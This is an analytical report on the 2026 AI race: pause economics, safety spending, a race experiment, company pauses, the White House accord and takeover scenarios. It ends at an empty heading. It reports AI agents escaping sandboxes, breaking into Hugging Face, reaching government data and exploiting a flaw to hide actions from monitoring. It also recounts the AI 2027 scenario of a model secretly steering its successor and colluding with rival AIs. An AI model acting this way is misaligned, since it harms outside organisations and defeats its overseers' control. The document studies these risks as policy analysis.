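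### When a leader would accept the risk of losing

A leader that pauses makes its own AI safer but may lose the race. How it weighs the two depends on how dangerous it thinks its AI is, how likely it is to stay ahead and how much it minds losing.

Suppose a four-month pause cuts the leader's risk of catastrophe in half. If a rival overtakes it, the rival's AI is as dangerous as the leader's would have been without the pause. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader gets 1 from winning safely, 0 from a catastrophe and something in between if a rival wins safely. It should pause if the risk without a pause is above the level in the last column:

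| Chance of staying ahead after a pause | Value of a rival's safe victory | Lowest risk that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 0 | 33% |
| **80%** | 0.5 | 20% |
| **95%** | 0.5 | 5% |

In the middle row, suppose the leader puts the risk at 30 percent. Without a pause, its expected payoff is 0.70. With a pause, it has an 80 percent chance of winning with a risk of only 15 percent, which contributes 0.68, and a 20 percent chance of losing to a rival, which contributes 0.07. The total is 0.75, so pausing is better. At a risk of 10 percent, the same calculation gives 0.85 with a pause and 0.90 without one, so the leader does not pause.

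If a company catches its AI trying to escape or sabotage safety research, its leaders may raise their estimate of the danger from 10 to 30 percent and decide to pause. Ambiguous evidence will move them less, especially if they already want to continue.

A longer lead makes the company more likely to stay ahead. In this example, raising that chance from 80 to 95 percent lowers the required risk from 20 to 5 percent, so a few extra months could matter more than a large change in beliefs about the danger.

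**Trust in the runner-up** has a similar effect. If the leader considered a rival's victory as good as its own, it would pause however small the risk. Trust is harder when the leader thinks the rival is careless as well as hostile. The leader may then think that hurrying is safer, but less careful companies can reason the same way.

**Uncertainty about the lead** makes a company spend less of it. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be three or nine months ahead, and wants to be sure of keeping two months for after the handoff. It can pause for only one month, whereas it could pause for four if it knew its lead was the average of six months. Uncertainty of this size is realistic, since the margin of error for a single model on Epoch AI's index can equal about five months of progress, and rivals may be hiding better models. Letting outsiders verify each company's progress could therefore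 lengthen a pause even if it didn't change anybody's values.

### Pressure from investors

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows some of the financial pressure on a careful company. The filing describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and a long pause would interrupt that cadence.

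Anthropic could afford to pause for a few months. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At those rates, if it used all its compute for safety research for four months, it would lose about $11 billion in revenue and still pay about $6 billion for compute. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. Pausing only capability research would cost much less at first, because customers could keep using the existing models.

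The bigger financial problem is that customers who left during a pause might not return afterwards. Anthropic needs fast-growing revenue because it has signed agreements for compute, chips and data centers worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some are conditional.

Shareholders would have limited power to stop Anthropic from pausing. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The founders would therefore be at least partly responsible if Anthropic didn't spend its lead on safety.

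As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic wants the whole industry to pace development but won't do so alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has a strong reason to continue just when it would pause under the roadmap. Still, companies write such filings for investors, and thezvi also thinks Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice more for safety than this one suggests.

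### What companies spend on safety now

A company's current spending on safety is an imperfect guide to what it would do with a lead, because the company may be saving its effort for more dangerous systems. But current spending does show how much safety work the company does when it could use the same chips and staff to compete.

Anthropic has published one of the few figures available. The Indian Express reports that 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12 percent for AI-driven research. Gan adds that the 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels. The week may also be unrepresentative, for example if a large training run had just begun or ended.

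Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower than 6 percent, because that figure covers only research compute. If research used 60 percent of the total, safety's share would be 3.6 percent. Six percent of everything Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would be about $540 million, so if the sample week was typical, it probably spent less than that on safety compute. Salaries for safety researchers would be additional.

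In 2024, a group of prominent AI researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because budgets include staff as well as compute.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on keeping superintelligence aligned. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that much compute. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only compute OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every six months, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been little more than 1 percent of the total two years later.

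*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence that competitors think safety work slows them down and do as little of it as possible. A closure is some evidence of this, but a company may move the researchers to other teams and continue some of their work. Determining how much it cut would require figures on safety staff and compute before and after the closure.

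Figures for safety spending are hard to find. Anthropic doesn't disclose in its filing how much it spends on safety research, and it describes the returns on that spending as unclear. It manages and assesses its compute as a single pool, without accounting for each type of work. Outside estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic put research and development at between half and three quarters of their compute spending in 2024 and 2025, but don't separate safety from the rest. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set a minimum amount of compute for safety.

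Even with better accounts, it would be hard to decide what counts as safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the model easier to sell. A company could therefore report a higher safety share by relabeling work it would have done anyway, without giving up any of its lead.

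## What companies did when safety and speed conflicted

Any model of an AI race depends on assumptions about how competitors respond to danger and to each other. Two researchers tested how people respond in a game played for a few pounds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a similar choice between safety and speed, with billions of dollars at stake.

### The game behind the experiment

The experiment builds on a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race toward a large prize and choose in each round whether to be safe or unsafe. An unsafe developer moves faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The chance of a setback grows with the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe.

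Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, and a developer that is always unsafe has a 60 percent chance of a setback. If the prize is close, it matters much more than the small earnings from each round, so we can ignore those. Let the prize be worth 1 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone. An unsafe winner gets there sooner, so the prize is worth 1.5 per round to it, but it keeps the prize only 40 percent of the time. Each developer can then expect:

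| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The level of risk changes the result. If *s* is the speed of unsafe development and *p* the chance of a setback for a developer that is always unsafe, then:

- Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.
- Developers who copy whoever is doing well end up safe when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

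With *s* at 1.5, the limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they drift toward being unsafe. This happens even between 67 and 78 percent, where the game becomes an assurance game, because being unsafe is still the better choice for a developer that has no idea what its rival will do.

When the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, developers gain if everyone cuts corners, and Han and colleagues warn that strict rules could do harm in that range. They get the same limits when the developers share the damage from a setback. But they count only the developers' gains. If a setback also hurt the public, safety would be worthwhile at a lower risk.

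If the prize is very distant, the earnings from each round matter more than winning. Developers can then be more careful than is good for them, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks. The same rule could therefore help or hurt depending on how close developers are to the prize, which is one of the things AI researchers disagree about most.

Who competes with whom can matter too. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate developers who compete only with their neighbors in a network. The results hardly change when every developer has the same number of rivals, but unsafe development becomes much rarer when a few have many rivals and most have few. The few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so they are probably closer to the first case.

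### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played the head of a company competing against one other person, and both could see each other's past choices, progress and risk.

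A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and it meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback for a player who always made the unsafe choice was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

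The game's payoffs imply the following expected earnings for two players who never change their behavior:

| Highest risk of a setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | £1.18 each | £1.22 each | 64% |
| **60%** | £1.18 each | £0.54 each | 56% |
| **90%** | £1.18 each | £0.14 each | 56% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but there was no difference. They had also expected people's general willingness to gamble, which they measured with a choice among lotteries, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

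People in the 10 percent group were somewhat less careful, but this comparison is weak. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

People often cut corners, and they could gain from it without running the maximum risk of 90 percent. In a game of nine rounds, a single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who was always safe, and it carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That choice raised the player's expected earnings from £1.18 to £1.99. The design therefore rewards players for cutting corners slightly more than their rival, which resembles the undercutting in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

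The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In the simpler versions of the analysis, someone with a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe option after a rival chose the safe one had about a 70 percent chance after a rival chose the unsafe one. The effect was smaller and only borderline significant in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance.

The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. When both had just been unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with the player who was ahead more likely to be unsafe again. The results therefore don't show that players who are behind are generally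 more reckless.

The game can show how people respond to a rival when they know the rules and the risks, but with a prize of £2, it can't show what executives would do when a mistake could kill people or ruin a company. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who caused them, so it leaves out the shared danger central to most models of an AI race. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group without competition for comparison. The experiment is best seen as modest evidence that carelessness and care can both spread from one competitor to another.

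### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's first pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues would predict for a leader with close rivals.

OpenAI made no such change before its first pause, which followed an accident. In July, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that for two weeks it stopped training meant to prepare models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

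The company could have paused for business reasons alone, without fearing a catastrophe. A company whose software breaks into another company's systems may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, and it can't be sure the software won't do it again the next day. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, for several weeks that summer. The two companies may have been responding to each other, or each may have had its own reasons to worry about similar systems.

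### Calls for pacing and a second pause

In September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the call. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

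OpenAI did stop training again that month, but because of another escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That day it restarted reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and the in-house use of frontier models.

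Early news coverage gave a different reason. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to the behavior of OpenAI's agents on government websites. In one case, agents found digital keys that gave access to data at the US Department of Education, though they collected only public information. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, says OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after disclosing such incidents on Friday, September 25.

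But the 11-day pause ended on October 1, so it must have started around September 20. At least part of it began before the disclosure, so bad publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may have made the pause broader. Teknisk Ukeblad notes that politicians and technology experts were pressing AI developers to slow down and rein in their agents.

OpenAI used the 11 days mainly to improve containment. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and barred internet access before it resumed training. These measures make escape harder but don't make a model less likely to attempt it.

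It is also unclear how good the repairs were, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to continue. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed the company's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they hadn't verified this.

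OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Shelving a release costs a company revenue, but it doesn't have to slow development if the company can still use the model for its own research.

### The White House accord

On September 29, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is supposed to set up:

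- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results. It says that turning these steps into law later "may make sense". It doesn't mention how fast companies may develop AI.

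Gan argues that companies would race as fast as before under the accord because they would still gain just as much from speeding up. For the same reason, he doesn't expect them to keep a voluntary promise to slow down.

The audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. If every company doubled its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to about 68 percent, and companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 59 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would cut the risk to 5 percent. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't change this comparison.

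Gan's argument leaves out one way audits could slow a race. Both of OpenAI's pauses began after an AI model got out of its restricted environment. An auditor who finds such problems sooner, or makes them harder to ignore, could cause more pauses even without authority over speed. In Gan's model, danger builds up smoothly and companies never stop because of an accident or a warning. He also says the model can't be used to judge how well the accord's monitoring would work.

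That effect would depend on companies being willing to stop when an auditor finds a problem. The accord doesn't require them to, and the pressure to continue would be greatest in a close race. Gan's conclusion therefore seems right about the incentives, but it may be too strong as a forecast of what companies would do.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later, on November 30, Amodei published a second essay announcing that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment before training a more capable model.

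Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay will probably set its progress back by less than six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

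This is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a company will give up some speed for safety without being forced to. It went further than thezvi expected, since he had taken Anthropic's filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down alone. It also went beyond Anthropic's February policy, which no longer required the company to pause in a close race. In August, Anthropic's best released model was less than a month ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, so a full six-week delay could have let OpenAI take the lead.

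Anthropic may have had other motives. It had raised $81.3 billion in its November 19 public share sale, so it had the money to wait. In the same essay, Amodei called for federal laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside experts inside each company. A company that has already slowed down is more convincing when it asks for such laws, and may find them easier to comply with than its rivals would. But Anthropic could have campaigned for these laws without delaying its next model.

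Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. If one of three racing companies finished the takeoff period six weeks later and the others carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent. If all three finished six weeks later, it would fall to about 72 percent. Both effects are small, and the safety work Anthropic does during the delay could matter more than the delay itself.

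### Whether rivals slowed down too

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Such limits might matter a great deal later, but they wouldn't require OpenAI to delay anything now.

OpenAI was also expanding its business. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that in December the company agreed to keep supplying its models, including Astra, to a coding tool owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI. In August it had planned to end the arrangement because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. The new agreement has stronger protections governing SpaceX's use of the models and their outputs. Selling existing models more widely brings in money that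 could pay for more training, but it doesn't show that OpenAI sped up its training.

It is hard to tell whether anyone took advantage of the pauses. At the usual rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise by less than half a point in 11 days and by about 1.7 points in six weeks. Both gains are smaller than the margin of error for a single model. Release dates don't help much either. A company that releases a model during a rival's pause probably began training it months earlier, and one that uses the pause to train a better model may not release it until the following year.

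### How the predictions fared

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work while they had close competitors. This contradicts the most pessimistic version of the view that competition reduces safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is barely ahead gives up almost all safety.

OpenAI's precautions were mostly in its own interest, because an agent that breaks into other organizations' systems creates legal and commercial problems for the company. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. These risks resemble the private setbacks in the experiment more than a catastrophe that would hurt all competitors equally. OpenAI's willingness to pause for them is therefore weak evidence that it would take precautions that only protect the public.

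Anthropic's delay and the executives who endorsed pacing give some support to the view that shared danger restrains rivals. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that are level in the race keep pacing only as long as their rivals do. Anthropic will decide in January whether to resume. If it resumes on schedule because its safeguards are ready, that would fit its stated reason for waiting. If it resumes before they are ready because OpenAI didn't slow down, that would fit Gan's prediction that voluntary restraint doesn't last.

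The pauses were also much shorter than a careful leader would need. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes that a leading company spends two to nine months on safety, while Anthropic's delay was six weeks at the time of its announcement. A company may be saving its lead for more dangerous systems, as AI Futures Project's roadmap recommends, but outsiders can't yet distinguish it from a company that never intends to spend more time on safety.

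A few months of events aren't enough to tell which view is right. There were only a handful of pauses at two companies, and nobody knows what those companies would have done without rivals, or without politicians threatening to regulate them. Which view is right could also depend on the stakes. A company that pauses for 11 days loses relatively little if a competitor can gain only half a point on an index in that time. Near the end of a takeoff period, the same 11 days might decide who wins, but continuing would also be more dangerous.

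## Whether governments would stay out, and where the race would end

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026. AI companies may not keep that freedom until the end of the race, because AI that can design weapons or break into military networks matters to governments too. A government that steps in could slow the race or join it.

### Why light government involvement may not last

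Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. In their Light-Touch scenario, company executives and boards remain in charge of AI development. The government may buy AI for its armed forces and help protect models from theft, much as it works with defense contractors. This arrangement alarms China less than a military project would, so China has less reason to race or to sabotage American companies.

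They call the present version of this scenario untenable. They expect AI to surpass people at work that matters to the economy and national security, and they find it hard to imagine governments staying out once that happens. Companies would probably also release very capable open models, which could help terrorists make biological weapons.

But more government involvement wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, as their ratings of the four scenarios show:

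| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worldwide halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US government project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threats of sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgments. They think a government project would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but it would make war and dictatorship more likely and leave the risk of losing control high.

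Barnett and Scher see three ways Light-Touch could end without a catastrophe. One country or company could gain a decisive military advantage and stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Democracies could develop defenses so good that other people's AI no longer threatened them. Or the United States and China could agree to inspect each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher think all three would fail if AI turned out to be hard to align, because development would continue in each case.

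Their argument gives good reasons to expect governments to become more involved. It gives weaker reasons to expect them to limit the speed of development, since a government that sees AI as a source of military power may want it sooner.

### How likely a government takeover is

In 2025, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy whether the government would lead the first project to build an AI that lets leading teams improve algorithms ten times as fast as they could without it. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model.

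The participants' median estimates of the chance of a government project averaged 34 percent, assuming that someone in the United States is the first to build such an AI and does so by 2035. On average, their 90 percent ranges ran from 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts thought a government project more likely (40 percent) than the forecasters did (28 percent).

| Form of government project | Probability |
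|---|---|
| **Consortium of laboratories** | 14% |
| **One private contractor** | 9% |
| **Government laboratory** | 4% |
| **Nationalizing a company partway through** | 4% |
| **Compelling a company by law** | 3% |

Participants thought the government would prefer to cooperate with companies, partly because it lacks their expertise. They also expected military competition with China to push it toward its own project.

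Past innovations offer little guidance on whether governments would stay out of an AI race. The organizers showed participants 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the very large projects among them, but only 23 percent of the advances in AI. Someone who sees advanced AI as another Manhattan Project will therefore expect more government control than someone who sees it as another chatbot. Three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate.

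The remaining 66 percent includes cases where the government intervenes without leading the project, such as a law that lets the president stop any training run but leaves the finished model with a company. The 34 percent includes projects controlled by the military or an intelligence agency, which might go as fast as they could, so it isn't a forecast of restraint. Participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or such an agency would control a government project, which makes about 16 percent overall.

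### Whether states would sabotage each other's AI

A foreign government could also hold the race back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that when a state gets close to superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to disable its AI project. If the state loses control of the AI, its rivals are in danger along with everyone else, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them.

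Rival governments could start by bribing insiders or hacking the AI project to spoil its training data. If that didn't work, they could attack the power supply or cooling of its data centers, and as a last resort they could bomb the buildings. Moving the data centers underground would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to attack a project like this. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat of attack alone could stop states from trying to dominate each other. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If this deterrence worked, superintelligence would arrive later, even without a treaty.

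The most serious objection is that a rival might notice too late. Barnett and Scher explain that deterrence works only if states can detect and stop a project before it produces the AI they fear. In Gan's model, a company at full speed gets through the second half of the takeoff period in about three months. If a rival discovered the project two months after the halfway point and needed two more months to prepare an attack, it would be about a month too late.

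Detection is fairly easy as long as progress requires enormous data centers. It would be much harder if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous. Security would also have to be weak enough for foreign spies to see what was happening, but strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model. A president might threaten to bomb Chinese data centers and then decide not to risk a war.

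Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence has to be maintained. They want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation, build data centers far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them. Governments would have to choose most of these measures, so if nobody chooses a policy, states might sabotage each other's AI projects without achieving stable deterrence. The threat of sabotage would also do little to stop two American companies from racing each other for customers.

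### If governments wait for an emergency

A government may do very little until something frightens it, and then have to act within days. Governments spent about three years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect two years later. But President Kennedy and about 15 advisers had 13 days to deal with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

A president who suddenly came to fear superintelligence would probably be in Kennedy's position. The president would want to know how far behind China was, whether American companies could stop at the same time, and what Beijing would accept, but advisers might have only rough answers. The United States and China could perhaps agree on a temporary pause within weeks, but they would have to check it with spies, satellites and visits to data centers, because neither would yet trust more advanced technical methods. By one 2026 estimate,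 fewer than 100 people were thinking seriously full-time about how to monitor frontier AI.

There may also be no emergency until it's too late. Participants in the forecasting workshop pointed out that nothing dramatic has to happen when AI makes research ten times as fast, so the government might not react in time. Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow to deal with climate change. He warns that people may treat AI more like climate change if its dangers grow gradually and become politically disputed.

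The attack on Hugging Face was a visible warning, but the White House accord that followed was only voluntary. Binding limits would apparently require a bigger shock.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The White House became more involved in AI in autumn 2026 without limiting the speed of development. When it presented its accord with the industry, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the head of the intelligence services. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

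The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company keeps its promises.

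The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which also announced a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

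Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they agreed a person must be involved before any major military operation begins. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency's report that Xi also wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would apply.

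The military agreement restricts how armies use AI but leaves companies free to develop it as fast as they like. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The guardrails could become a real governance choice if they included binding limits. The incident channel might help in an emergency, since the two governments would already know whom to call. In early December 2026, however, developers still set the pace of AI development.

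### How people could lose control of AI

The race ending of the AI 2027 scenario follows a company that uses each generation of AI to build the next. The company finds signs that the latest one, Agent-4, is misaligned, but carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. The successor wins the trust of officials, who give it more and more control over the economy and the armed forces. American and Chinese AIs then make a deal that serves their own interests. Once the AIs no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone.

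Competition does the most damage when the company decides to keep using Agent-4. With a two-year lead, the company might have stopped using it. The rest of the story depends on how hard AI is to align, because Agent-4 has to be misaligned and clever enough to hide what it is doing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, said in 2026 that people would more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. After that, he expects progress to be too fast, and the AI's work too complex, for people to keep up. He also worries that a misaligned AI might behave well until it no longer had to, in which case companies couldn't find the problem by trial and error.

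Hendrycks and colleagues also think people would very likely lose control if anyone ran fully automated AI research at full speed. But they expect rivals to sabotage such a project, so they don't conclude that the race will end that way.

Barak considers the AI 2027 ending possible but less likely. In his experience, today's models misbehave in ways connected to their assigned task. A model might cheat on a test, for example, but it wouldn't pretend to take the test while secretly pursuing its own goal. If this remains true, companies can use AI to monitor AI, because the monitor would have no secret goal that would make it cover for the model it is watching.

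The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description fairly well, since they were apparently looking for information about a test they were taking. But they broke into another company to get it. Barak accepts that this kind of misbehavior could cause extreme harm once people use AI for more important work.

Barak also doubts that misalignment would stay the same while AI builds better AI. If each generation is 10 percent less misaligned than the last, about a third of the original misalignment is left after ten generations, but if each is 10 percent more misaligned, there is 2.6 times as much. He thinks companies can make misalignment shrink if they invest enough in the problem. A company in a close race might start on the next generation before finding out whether misalignment was shrinking or growing.

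### How one company or state could end up with the power

AI 2027 has another ending, in which the leading company slows down and keeps its AI under control. A small group of people then controls superintelligence, and nobody can take it away from them.

Kokotajlo considers this the greatest danger after losing control of AI. He thinks one to three companies could end up doing nearly all the work in the economy. Governments would then have less reason to care about citizens who no longer had jobs. The companies would decide in private what values to give their AI, and they could swing elections with chatbots whose bias was too subtle for anyone to notice. Eventually their AI might command armies of robots.

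Barak worries more about what a government could do. An official who receives an illegal order can refuse it, resign or tell a journalist, but an AI system that replaced the official might obey. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not notice abuses in time. He is less worried that AI will leave most people permanently poor, as long as they can still vote for governments that share the wealth.

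A race ends in dictatorship only if the winner's lead lasts, or if the winner quickly uses it to do something others can't reverse. A close race makes both less likely, so Barak worries about safety policies that would reduce the number of competing AI companies. But a close race also leaves the leader less time for safety work, which may make people more likely to lose control of AI.

A government takeover wouldn't necessarily help. In the table above, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as higher under a US government project than under Light-Touch. But they doubt that having several private companies would spread power much, because AI could still cause enormous inequality and someone could seize power by extortion.

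### How the race could lead to war

States could also go to war before anyone builds superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its missiles. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could believe they would win. A state that expected its rival to become invincible might attack while it still could.

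Some of these fears may be groundless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack.

They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, since China doesn't yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this conclusion isn't independent support for that paper.

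Hendrycks and colleagues think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, even if the United States outpaced China and kept control of its AI but didn't get a decisive weapon. China would still see the attempt as a bid for domination, and relations would deteriorate even though the balance of power had barely changed.

Barak describes a longer route to war. People blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows data center construction. Companies reserve their scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and takes new models off the market. From then on, companies and the security services use the best AI in secret, and China starts its own secret program. One side eventually believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

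In this scenario, a badly designed government restriction helps cause the war. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess", his term for a combination of problems like this one. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that no country had intended.

### How competition could end well

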